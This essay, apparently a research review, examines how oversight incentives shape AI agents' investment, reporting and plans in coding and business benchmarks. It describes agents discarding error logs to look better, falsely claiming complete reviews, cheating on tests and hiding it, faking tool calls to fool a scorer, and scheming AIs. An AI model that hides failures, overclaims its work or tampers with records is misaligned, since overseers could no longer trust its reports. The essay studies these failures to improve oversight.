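In Terry's model, short-term pressure raises the value of the average firm by about 1%, which also gives the sceptics some support. Managers in the model enjoy running large research programmes and would spend more on them than the owners want, so boards restrain them by penalising missed targets. The loss falls mainly on other firms and customers, who would have benefited from the research. Terry estimates that this pressure lowers social welfare by about 1%.

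That gain in firm value depends on the assumption that managers have a taste for research. Terry builds this taste into the model and estimates its strength from how firms behave near their targets. Without it, the same pressure would make firms underinvest. The company with the booking system would likewise need to find out whether its agent has a bias that the review would offset. If training has given the agent a habit of writing far too many tests, a monthly review that favours visible features might bring it closer to the right amount.

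### Scientists on long and short funding

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared two ways of funding life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people for several years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health had shorter review cycles, required results specified in advance and were harder to renew after a failure. The economists weighted the comparison group to resemble the Hughes scientists before their appointment, then compared how each group's output changed.

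The Hughes scientists published roughly 39% more papers overall and nearly twice as many in the most-cited 1%. They also had more flops and moved further from their earlier topics, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

We can't credit all of this to the longer review cycle, because the Hughes scientists also had more freedom and a more forgiving renewal process. The institute also selected them, perhaps for promise that didn't show in their earlier papers. The comparison supports long, tolerant funding as a package. To isolate the effect of the review cycle, a funder would have to randomly assign scientists to shorter or longer terms with the same money, freedom and renewal rules.

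### Agents that extend their own code

Coding agents are a closer match to the booking system, because an agent that maintains software has to build on its own earlier work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models on 36 programming problems, each with three to eight rounds. In every round, the agent received a new specification and extended the code it had already written, without seeing the tests or later specifications. In one problem, the agent builds a search tool for Python files and later has to add support for other programming languages. An agent that designs the first version around Python alone will then have to rewrite a lot of code.

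Orlanski and colleagues measured how far the code's complexity had piled up in a few large functions, which they call structural erosion. Each function $f$ gets a weight

$$m(f) = C(f)\sqrt{L(f)},$$

where $C$ counts the independent paths through the function and $L$ is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with $C > 10$.

The best agent passed all the tests in 14.8% of rounds, and no agent completed a whole problem. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 software projects written mostly by people. It averaged 0.68 for agents and 0.34 for those projects. The comparison is rough because agents add a whole feature each round, while a human change can be a small fix.

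The agents could have written cleaner code. The standard prompt asked them only to solve the problem and keep track of dependencies. When Orlanski and colleagues told three of the models to avoid wasteful and overcomplicated code, erosion fell by 34% to 58%. But the code still deteriorated over the rounds at about the same rate, except with one model whose code improved. Some of the neglect therefore came from the prompt, while the continuing decline looks more like a limit of skill. With the instruction, the share of rounds that passed every test also fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points, so upkeep worsened immediate results, as in the economic models.

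Untidy code matters to the company only if it makes later work harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* by having an agent do the same later task twice, once starting from code that human developers had written for the earlier tasks and once from code the agent had written for them. The benchmark has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 real projects, and the comparison covers 1,996 pairs of runs.

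Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. If all the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap grew to 14 points. Two thirds of the code that agents inherited from themselves already failed some earlier test, and later work rarely repaired it. When the inherited code passed every earlier test and hadn't already solved the next task, agents did 2.7 points better from their own code, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.1.

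So the harm came mainly from broken behaviour, and hardly at all from code that worked but was badly organised. The agents never saw the tests, so they probably didn't know what they had broken. Breaking code unknowingly isn't a choice to save effort at the expense of later rounds, although more work on their own tests might have caught the faults.

Three short tasks may be too few for bad organisation to matter, since the developers' own version of a typical change was only 17 lines long. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which follows agents through longer sequences, reports more rework and error recovery as earlier shortcuts accumulate. *SWE-CI* (2026) reports that 20 models struggled to keep code working over long sequences of changes, and again the main problem was that new changes broke old features.

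### Agents that run simulated businesses

In a simulated business, an agent also has to decide how much money to spend now for later gain. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave agents a fictional software company with $1 million in cash and no customers. The agents ran it for 500 simulated days and were scored on the cash left at the end. Only three of 16 models finished above the starting balance in their best run. A simple set of fixed rules did better than all 16, but the researchers had tried many versions of those rules and picked the best, an advantage the agents didn't have.

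Claude Opus 4.7 behaved much like a manager who underinvests. It repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash, and its best run ended with about $71,000. Claude Fable 5 kept revising its plans until late in the simulation and finished its best run with $12.6 million.

But only the final balance counted for Opus 4.7, which had no quarterly forecast to meet. The review weight was therefore zero, and the model's thrift can't have been an attempt to impress a reviewer. It may have misjudged what the spending would bring in, or carried over a habit from training on short tasks, where caution had worked well. We can't tell which from its behaviour in the simulation.

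The end of the simulation did give agents a reason to stop investing, because money that arrives after day 500 doesn't count. On day 469, Fable 5 wrote a cash model in which weekly operations spending fell from $35,000 to $14,000 over the next four weeks. This is sensible for the score, but it would be a bad way to run a company that continues after day 500. An agent can only time such cuts well if it knows when the run will end. In *MerchantBench* (2026), a simulation of an online shop, one agent wrongly concluded on day 282 that the run would end on day 285. It stopped filling empty product slots although 83 days remained, and noticed the mistake only after day 285.

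Agents also handle reserves badly. Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, put agents in charge of a company's finances for 132 simulated months. Each month the agent could bring the accounts up to date, try to raise money or do nothing. New money took one to six months to arrive, so an agent that waited until cash was short could easily run out first. Only 16% of runs avoided running out of cash. A model with 9 billion parameters did significantly better than its 397-billion-parameter counterpart.

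Mistakes in planning can produce too little preparation or too much. In the simulated job market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), agents that thought only one period ahead too often bid for work when they should have been training. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), a study of supply chains, agents gave too little weight to stock that was already on its way. An agent that forgets a delivery will tend to order the same goods again, which leads to excess stock. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), some agents running a start-up took on too much at once.

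In *RetailBench* (2026), a simulation of a shop, agents failed because they gathered too little evidence, used it poorly and changed policy inconsistently. An agent pursuing only the final result could make all these mistakes. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing incentives. It tests whether agents that run simulated coffee businesses inflate their figures under pressure to meet performance targets, though this concerns false reporting rather than how much the agents invest.

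### An experiment that varies the review cycle

None of these experiments varies only how often an overseer judges the agent. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu ran a 50-day version of their simulation, and no agent they tested finished above its starting balance. This suggests that long plans aren't the agents' only problem. But a shorter run leaves less time to earn back the cost of winning customers, so it changes which investments are worth making.

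A better test would run the booking system through the same simulated year and vary only whether the verdicts that count towards an agent's score come every week, every month, every quarter or only at the end. All the agents would receive the same information on the same dates, since frequent reviews might otherwise help simply by giving an agent more feedback.

The agents judged only at the end, on the system's true value, would show how skilled they are. Because the experimenters write the simulation, they can calculate the best amount of repair work. Suppose that amount is 100 units, the agents judged at the end invest 60 and those judged monthly invest 30. Lack of skill then accounts for 40 units of the monthly group's 70-unit shortfall, and the monthly verdicts account for the other 30. The experimenters could also vary whether the overseer sees how much the agent invests, which in theory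 can turn underinvestment into overinvestment.

It would be worth running the experiment both with and without training on the verdicts, because an agent that only reads about monthly reviews in its prompt may ignore them.

Such an experiment needs many more runs than the three per model in *CEO-Bench*, where the same model could last all 500 days in one run and go bankrupt much earlier in another. A standard rule of thumb is that an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups requires about $16/d^2$ runs in each. Detecting half a standard deviation would take 64 runs per review cycle, or 256 for all four. Fable 5's best run cost $265, so 256 runs at that price would cost about $68,000 before any training.

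## How do hidden information and incentives distort an agent's reports?

An agent can get a better verdict by changing what the overseer learns about its work, without changing how much it invests. She learns about the work from records, such as logs and dashboards, and from what the agent tells her. Records mislead her when they leave out something that matters, and the agent can tell her something false.

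### What looks good in an incomplete record

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards when people judge an agent from incomplete records. Let $s$ stand for everything that happens in one attempt at a task. The overseer sees only a record of it, $O(s)$, and several courses of events can leave the same record. From the record she forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, the probability she gives to each course of events $s'$ that might lie behind it. If an attempt is really worth $G(s)$ to her, it appears to be worth

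$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

When she compares two attempts, Lang and colleagues assume that she prefers the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}},$$

where $d$ is how much more the first attempt appears to be worth, and $\beta$ is how reliably she picks the one that looks better. Given enough comparisons, a reward model can work back from her choices to $G_{\text{obs}}$, apart from a constant that doesn't affect what the agent should do. Standard RLHF treats her as if she had seen everything, so it mistakes $G_{\text{obs}}$ for $G$. Training then favours the behaviour with the highest average apparent worth, $J_{\text{obs}}$, even if another behaviour has a higher average true worth, $J$.

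An attempt's overestimation error, $E^+$, is how much better it looks than it is, and its underestimation error, $E^-$, is how much worse it looks than it is. Neither can be below zero. Lang and colleagues use these errors to compare the agent that RLHF produces with one that does what is truly best. The RLHF agent shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent worth are both higher than the best agent's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true worth are both lower than the best agent's.

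Reducing the overseer's error can be a failure if it takes time needed for other work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The adviser ends up better informed, but they never discuss what to do next.

The main theorem concerns cases where the truly best behaviour doesn't look best and the best-looking behaviour isn't truly best. If the events fully determine the record, the trained agent must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. An attempt's apparent worth minus its true worth always equals $E^+ - E^-$, so the averages satisfy

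$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \overline{E}^+ - \overline{E}^-.$$

The trained agent has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best agent, so its $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. Because this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, overestimation must have risen or underestimation must have fallen. A rise in overestimation along with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is called deceptive inflation. A fall in underestimation along with a lower $J$ is called overjustification.

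The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, so it holds whatever the overseer believes. It doesn't measure how much value is lost. Calling behavior "deceptive" here doesn't imply anything about the agent's intent, because the definition depends only on how the work looks and what it is worth.

### Hidden errors and needless logs

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs software while the overseer reads the log. In one version, the agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card and must decide whether to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. From that point on, a successful installation scores 10 and a failed one scores −5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. A hidden failure scores −6 because the overseer dislikes failures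 being hidden.

Suppose the installation works half the time. With a normal log, it is worth $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$ on average. Discarding the errors lowers this to 2, because a hidden failure loses 6 instead of 5. But suppose the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. She then expects a loss of 3 from such a log, which is better than a visible loss of 5. Discarding errors appears to be worth $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 3 = 3.5$, so RLHF selects it, which is called deceptive inflation. RLHF would select normal logging only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above five sixths.

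A suspicious overseer can cause a different problem, called overjustification. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers, because an attempt loses 3.5 on average. But if the overseer is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, stopping looks to the overseer like a loss of 5.4. The trained agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, with normal logging, to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

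In the other version, the agent has installed Python and must decide whether to add NumPy, a package for numerical work. The normal log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can switch on a verbose log that confirms success at length, but the overseer would prefer not to read it. A successful installation is worth 5, a failed one is worth −1, and a verbose log of a success subtracts 1. The installation succeeds half the time.

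The table gives the average true worth of each choice, with its apparent worth in brackets. The altered log discards errors in the CUDA rows and is verbose in the NumPy rows.

| Task and overseer's belief | Stop | Install, normal log | Install, altered log | RLHF selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, works 50% of the time; silence means hidden failure: 50% | 0 (−3) | 2.5 (2.5) | 2 (3.5) | Altered log |
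| CUDA, works 10% of the time; silence means hidden failure: 90% | 0 (−5.4) | −3.5 (−3.5) | −4.4 (−3.9) | Normal log |
| NumPy, works 50% of the time; silence means success: 10% | 0 (0.5) | 2 (−0.25) | 1.5 (1.5) | Verbose log |
| NumPy, works 50% of the time; silence means success: 90% | 0 (4.5) | 2 (1.75) | 1.5 (1.5) | Stop |

Lang and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons from a simulated overseer in these four settings, and the resulting agents made the choices in the last column, none of which was truly best. In the final row, the agent skips NumPy and lets the overseer assume it is there. This meets the definition of overjustification as well as deceptive inflation, because underestimation and true worth both fall, even though the agent isn't justifying anything.

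The backup repair in the booking system resembles the silent NumPy installation, because a working repair looks much like no repair until the database fails. The agent may write long reports about backups if the overseer is too sceptical, or leave the backups unrepaired if she is too trusting.

### Can training allow for what the overseer missed?

If developers know what the overseer saw and what she would conclude from it, they can fit a reward model that takes her beliefs into account. Lang and colleagues tried this in the same four settings, and the agent made the choice that was actually best in three of them, including both NumPy cases.

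The agent still discarded CUDA errors in the first setting. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discards errors, so the overseer's comparisons reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success. If she thinks them equally likely, her choices fit a reward of 10 for each, but they also fit a reward of 30 for success with errors discarded and −10 for success with errors kept. An agent trained on the second pair of rewards would have a strong reason to discard errors.

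More generally, her feedback can't distinguish $G$ from $G + G'$ if

$$\sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\,G'(s') = 0 \quad \text{for every record } o.$$

Here $G'$ must also be a sum of rewards for the individual states that the agent passes through. In the NumPy example, this condition leaves only $G' = 0$, so her feedback is enough to recover what she values. In the CUDA example, her feedback isn't enough, however many comparisons she makes. Lang and colleagues attribute the correct choice in the second CUDA setting to luck. They also found a case where a reward that fits the feedback perfectly leads to worse behaviour than ignoring the overseer's limited view.

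The method also needs an accurate description of what the overseer believes. When her feedback leaves no ambiguity, small mistakes in that description cause only small mistakes in the reward. But nobody forms a belief about every possible state of a large software system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect of the few features they care about.

Sometimes a record contains so little information that no way of scoring it gives the agent a reason to choose the better action. Lang and colleagues show this with an example of the following form. Suppose a thorough repair and a superficial one leave the same log, except that the thorough repair occasionally causes a visible outage. If the overseer scores the clean log above the outage, the agent does better with the superficial repair, which always produces the clean log. If she scores the outage higher, the agent does best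 by causing one. She would need a more informative record, such as a test that restores the database from a backup, or the results themselves.

The distortion would also disappear if she knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, because her estimates would then be right on average. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Testing copies of an agent before deployment gives her some of this knowledge, as it does with hidden investment.

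### What the agent tells her

Lang and colleagues assume that the record depends only on what happened. They leave out agents that report to the overseer themselves, such as one that manages her money and tells her it is growing when it isn't.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled reports of this kind. Suppose the agent knows a plan's prospects, $\theta$, and the overseer knows only that they are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. She hears the agent's report and estimates $\theta$. She wants her estimate to equal $\theta$, while the agent wants it to equal $\theta + 0.1$. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between her estimate and the estimate they want. The agent can report anything without penalty, and the overseer can't check the report.

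Suppose an agent wants its overseer to believe its plan is worth 0.1 more than it is. If she took reports literally, an agent with a plan worth 0.5 would report 0.6. If she subtracted 0.1 from every report, it would report 0.7, so exact figures can't stay credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the agent in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the plan's true value.

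Suppose the agent has two messages, one for prospects below a cut-off $c$ and one for prospects above it. The overseer's best estimates are the midpoints of the two intervals, $c/2$ and $(1+c)/2$. An agent whose plan lies exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the messages. Otherwise agents with plans just to one side of it would gain by switching. At the cut-off the agent wants an estimate of $c + 0.1$, so this value must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

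$$c + 0.1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2} + \frac{1+c}{2}\right) = \frac{1+2c}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = 0.3.$$

The agent can send one of two messages, "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the overseer responds with estimates of 0.15 and 0.65 respectively. An agent with a plan worth 0.25 would like her to estimate 0.35. The lower estimate is 0.2 too low and the higher one is 0.3 too high, so the agent does better by truthfully reporting "below 0.3" than by exaggerating.

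Three messages wouldn't work. By the same reasoning at every cut-off, each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Three intervals would then have lengths of $w$, $w + 0.4$ and $w + 0.8$, which add up to more than 1. A smaller bias allows more detailed reports. With a bias of 0.05 the agent can use three messages, and with 0.01 it can use seven. At 0.25 or above, the overseer learns nothing from its reports.

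The intervals get longer towards the top, so bad news is more precise than good news. An overseer in this model learns a lot when the agent reports that a year-long plan is in trouble, but when it reports that the plan is on track, she learns only that the plan's prospects are in the upper 70% of the range.

The overseer isn't fooled on average, because her estimates and the plans both average 0.5. But her average squared error is about 0.031, compared with zero if the agent reported $\theta$ exactly and 0.083 if it reported nothing. Much like Stein's managers, the agent would also be better off if it could commit to honest reports. Its bias gains it nothing on average, and it suffers from her errors too.

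An agent with a bias of 0.1 doesn't want the overseer to overrate a plan too much, perhaps because she would then give it work that it can't complete. An agent that cared only about getting a high estimate would always send the message that produced the highest one, so its messages couldn't be informative. An agent trained only on the overseer's verdicts is close to this case, and a fixed reward model could keep overrating its confident reports.

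Reports are more useful when the agent can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach with older models in which the sender can withhold information but can't falsify it. In those models, silence can be informative. If an agent would always report a successful restore test, the overseer can treat a missing report as bad news.

### False reports of finished work

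Nobody can verify in January that a repair will prevent an outage in July. It is much easier to check whether the agent made the repair at all, but agents often misreport even that.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files for tasks such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs. The models could take in all the files at once, and the prompts asked the agents to explain what their review had covered. A program used the record of each run to list the files the agent had opened, and the language model Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's final report with that list. A file counted as read if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it.

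Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined rate of false claims and omissions ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models in the same family were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

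Agents read every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409. Even if they also claimed to have read every file in all 366 complete reviews, such claims were true less than half the time.

The false claims also hid real problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had read every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew that more checking was needed.

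These rates come from five demanding scenarios that Smyth and colleagues developed mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. Simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore show that false reports are easy to find under fairly natural conditions, but they are a poor guide to how often agents misreport everyday work.

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, the agent misstated what it had done in 679 cases (10.3%). One user found that an agent hadn't updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of episodes of misaligned behaviour. Both percentages are shares of recorded problems, so neither measures how often an ordinary report is false.

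Developers have found the behaviour in their own tests and reported it in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's capabilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" as one of the misaligned behaviours found in coding work, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents (helper agents it delegates to) without checking them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* also reports that the model goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the card advises people to supervise the model's coding, particularly on long tasks, but objects that many users couldn't recognise a mistake in time and that people want capable agents so that they don't have to supervise them.

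Some models report on their work much more honestly. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's card of June 2026, describes a test in which models summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review of that model's card, also reports a marked improvement in honesty.

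Yet the same Fable 5 misled the reader in about 75% of its incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' tests. A likely reason is that a failing test is easy to notice, while an agent notices an unread file only if it checks its list. Anthropic may also have trained its models on cases like failing tests, and the habit of admitting them may not have carried over to unread files. Either way, a good score for admitting visible failures is weak evidence that an agent will report what it left undone over a whole year.

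### Mistakes, trained-in polish and deception

Suppose the agent reports in January that the backups work, and they don't. It may have made an error, such as misreading the output of a test. Training may also have given it a habit of writing reports that sound complete, called trained-in polish, so that it would have written much the same thing whether or not it had tested the backups. Or the report may be deliberate deception, in which the agent saw the test fail and reported success so that the overseer would approve its work.

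Researchers can count false reports without knowing what caused them. *MCAIR* (2026), a study of how to detect and correct such reports, calls a report "unfaithful" if it leads the user to believe the agent completed the task when it did not. The study avoids the word "deception" because it is ambiguous. Smyth and colleagues likewise judge only whether the agent did the work it reported. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, since better note-taking might prevent an error but would not prevent a lie.

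Errors have more time to spread in long tasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes agents that adopt a false assumption early, reuse it over many steps and become less likely to question it. If the agent in the booking system wrongly assumes in January that a scheduled job copies the database every night, it may honestly report for six months that backups are working.

But error is a poor explanation for many of the false claims in Smyth and colleagues' tests. If agents had merely lost count, they should have made false claims of completeness mostly when they had missed a file or two. Instead, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. That looks more like a habit of writing reports that claim completeness. Another test would be to count how often agents finish a job but report that they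 haven't. Confusion should produce some of these mistakes, whereas a habit of claiming completeness should produce very few.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways that training could create such a habit. Graders who see only the final report may directly reward false claims by scoring a confident claim above an honest admission. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always did the work it reported. Training would then never have penalized it for reporting work it hadn't done, and false reports would appear only when the work became tedious. Developers need graders who can check the work in the first case and harder training tasks in the second.

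Some evidence supports the first explanation. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI attributed false claims by its 2025 model o3 to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which came after that change, still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

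An earlier experiment seemed to show this effect of training directly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. People approved the model's work more often after RLHF, although it was hardly more often correct. In one version of the question task, they accepted 65% of the wrong answers, up from 41% before RLHF. Wen and colleagues called this "unintended sophistry" because the developers hadn't intended it.

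That evidence is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found what they consider major bugs in the code, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims, though they say these new results are not comprehensive. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but the 2024 experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

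Deliberate deception is harder to establish because it requires showing that the agent had access to the truth and acted to hide it from the overseer. The best evidence is behaviour that makes sense only if the agent expects an inspection. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the model cheated in METR's evaluation and then tried to hide the cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Citing METR's investigation, Smyth and colleagues report that agents that expected the scorer to read their transcripts tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

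Faked tool calls are hard to explain as confusion or a polished writing style. They came from agents trying to beat a scorer in a security test, so they don't show that an agent running a booking system would do the same. But they weaken the main safeguard against false reports, comparing what an agent says with a record of what it did, because that comparison works only if the agent can't write to the record.

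## Can a reviewer recognise a good long-term plan before it is carried out?

An overseer can often judge work that she couldn't have produced. The head of engineering at the booking company may not know how to design a better backup procedure, yet recognise one when the agent shows it to her. If she can do the same with plans that run for a year, she can approve or reject each proposal without waiting for results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith bases an argument on this possibility in his report *Scheming AIs*.

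### A billion dollars by the end of next year

Carlsmith thinks that training an AI to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to scheme, which means behaving well in training to gain power later. He therefore asks whether long-term work requires AIs with long-term goals. In his example, a person wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. She asks an AI for a plan, and during the year she asks for next steps that fit what has happened so far.

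The AI can work out a plan that would succeed, but it cares only about the reward the reviewer gives each proposal as it arrives, and it can't take control of that reward. If she can recognise good next steps, the AI's best way to earn reward is to propose steps that actually lead towards the billion. Its proposals then affect events a year ahead, even though the AI cares only about its next reward.

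Carlsmith claims only that this could work in some cases, and lists several reasons for doubt. Some tasks may be so hard that people can't judge proposals for them. Developers may be unable to keep an AI's goals that short-term, or someone may turn such an AI into one that pursues long-term goals. An AI with short-term goals may also lose out to AIs trained directly on long-term goals.

He adds that a reviewer's mistakes needn't be catastrophic. If the AI can persuade her to reward plans that won't work, she gets plans that look good and fail, rather than plans for seizing power. For the booking system, that might mean a wasted year. But this is reassuring only if she can still tell which plans are legal and ethical.

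### How reliable the judgement has to be

The argument needs more than the premise that "judging is easier than producing", as it is often summarised. As in RLHF, the AI scores highest by proposing whatever plan looks best to the overseer. She could rate nearly every plan correctly and still get a bad one if she overrates it enough to rank it first.

Suppose one plan in a thousand would earn the billion, and the overseer approves every plan that would work but also 1% of those that wouldn't. Out of a thousand plans, she would approve about eleven, and only one would work. For half of the plans she approves to work, she could wrongly approve only one bad plan in a thousand.

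The rarer good plans are, the more accurate the reviewer has to be. Rarity also makes good plans hard to produce, which is why she wanted help. An AI that selected for plans that work would improve her odds, but the AI in the example selects only for her approval, so nothing leads it to choose the plan that works over the ten that only look as if they would.

Reviewing one step at a time makes the overseer's job easier when results arrive along the way. Someone trying to earn a billion dollars can see within a few months whether any revenue is coming in, and can change course, but the overseer gets no such early sign from the backup repair.

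### Is judging easier than producing?

Computer scientists have a precise version of this question. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as sudoku. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve than to check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even if this belief is right, it doesn't follow that checking is easier than solving for other problems.

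His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a word and quits is enough. But no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

A commenter replied that an overseer doesn't need a general method, because she can send back any program she can't follow and ask for a plainer one. Another would require the programmer to supply a proof with the program, and would reject any proof that was too hard to check. The head of engineering could apply the same rule to repair plans, but would then turn down some good ones.

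Sending back any plan she is unsure about protects a reviewer only when she knows she is unsure. Wentworth worries about a producer who looks for cases that will fool her. If she wrongly feels sure about a plan, she won't send it back.

The two sides also disagree about everyday examples. Reviewing a scientific paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth answers that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. He thinks almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. The commenter replies that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

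That reply is right if the overseer can penalise what she catches. Suppose she detects one exaggerated plan in five. The agent then loses on average by exaggerating if the penalty is more than four times what it gains from an undetected exaggeration. But this works only for kinds of exaggeration that she sometimes detects, because even a large penalty has no effect if she never applies it.

### Plans that their users can't check

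In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth makes a broader case against the view, which he attributes to fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that people can generally verify solutions fairly easily. He believes that if he researched almost any of the things in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, chairs or refrigerator, he would find defects that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for those defects when he bought them, so the manufacturers had no reason to fix them. He expects the same problem when people delegate research to AI.

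One commenter had the opposite experience. When they learned more about popular products, they mostly found clever features that a buyer would never have thought of. A buyer also only needs a refrigerator that is better than none, not the best possible one.

An overseer can approve a repair plan knowing only that it is better than the alternative she has. Rewarding an agent for finding the best plan is harder, because she has to rank plans that all look good, and hidden defects can easily change the ranking.

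Wentworth gives two cases where checking fails more completely. In the first, he is given a proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He couldn't check the proof, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether it describes them correctly. In the second, a hundred workers build an expensive product that fails if any one of them makes a mistake. After a failed launch, a worker who did his best still doesn't know whether his part was at fault, because finding out would be a large and costly project.

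The second case also suggests a limit to what reviewers can learn from experience. They learn to recognise good plans partly by seeing which earlier plans worked. If nobody can trace a failure to its cause, reviewers won't get much better at recognising good plans by reviewing more of them.

### Research ideas rated before and after the work

Research proposals allow a direct test, because experts can rate an idea before someone else carries it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, ran this test on 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, which experts had already rated as written proposals. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had generated the other 24.

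Si and colleagues randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who had three months to carry it out and write a short paper. The researchers spent 103 hours on average. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing whether the idea came from a person or a model. All scores run from 1 to 10. For the effectiveness score before the work, raters judged how effective they expected the idea to be.

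| Source of ideas | Overall, before | Overall, after | Effectiveness, before | Effectiveness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (19) | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI agent (24) | 5.4 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas before they were carried out, and slightly lower afterwards. Chance could explain the final difference, but it is unlikely to explain why the AI ideas' scores fell so much further. Their effectiveness score dropped by 1.9 points, while the score for human ideas hardly changed.

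The ratings also did little to identify the better ideas within each group. For the AI ideas, the correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. For overall scores it was −0.09. For the human ideas, the correlations were 0.02 for effectiveness and 0.16 for overall scores.

Suppose that plans' ratings and results both follow bell curves, with a correlation of $r$ between them. If an overseer picks the highest-rated of 100 plans, that plan's expected result is about $2.5r$ standard deviations above the average. This is a gain of about 2.5 standard deviations if the ratings are perfect ($r = 1$), but only about 0.4 if $r = 0.17$.

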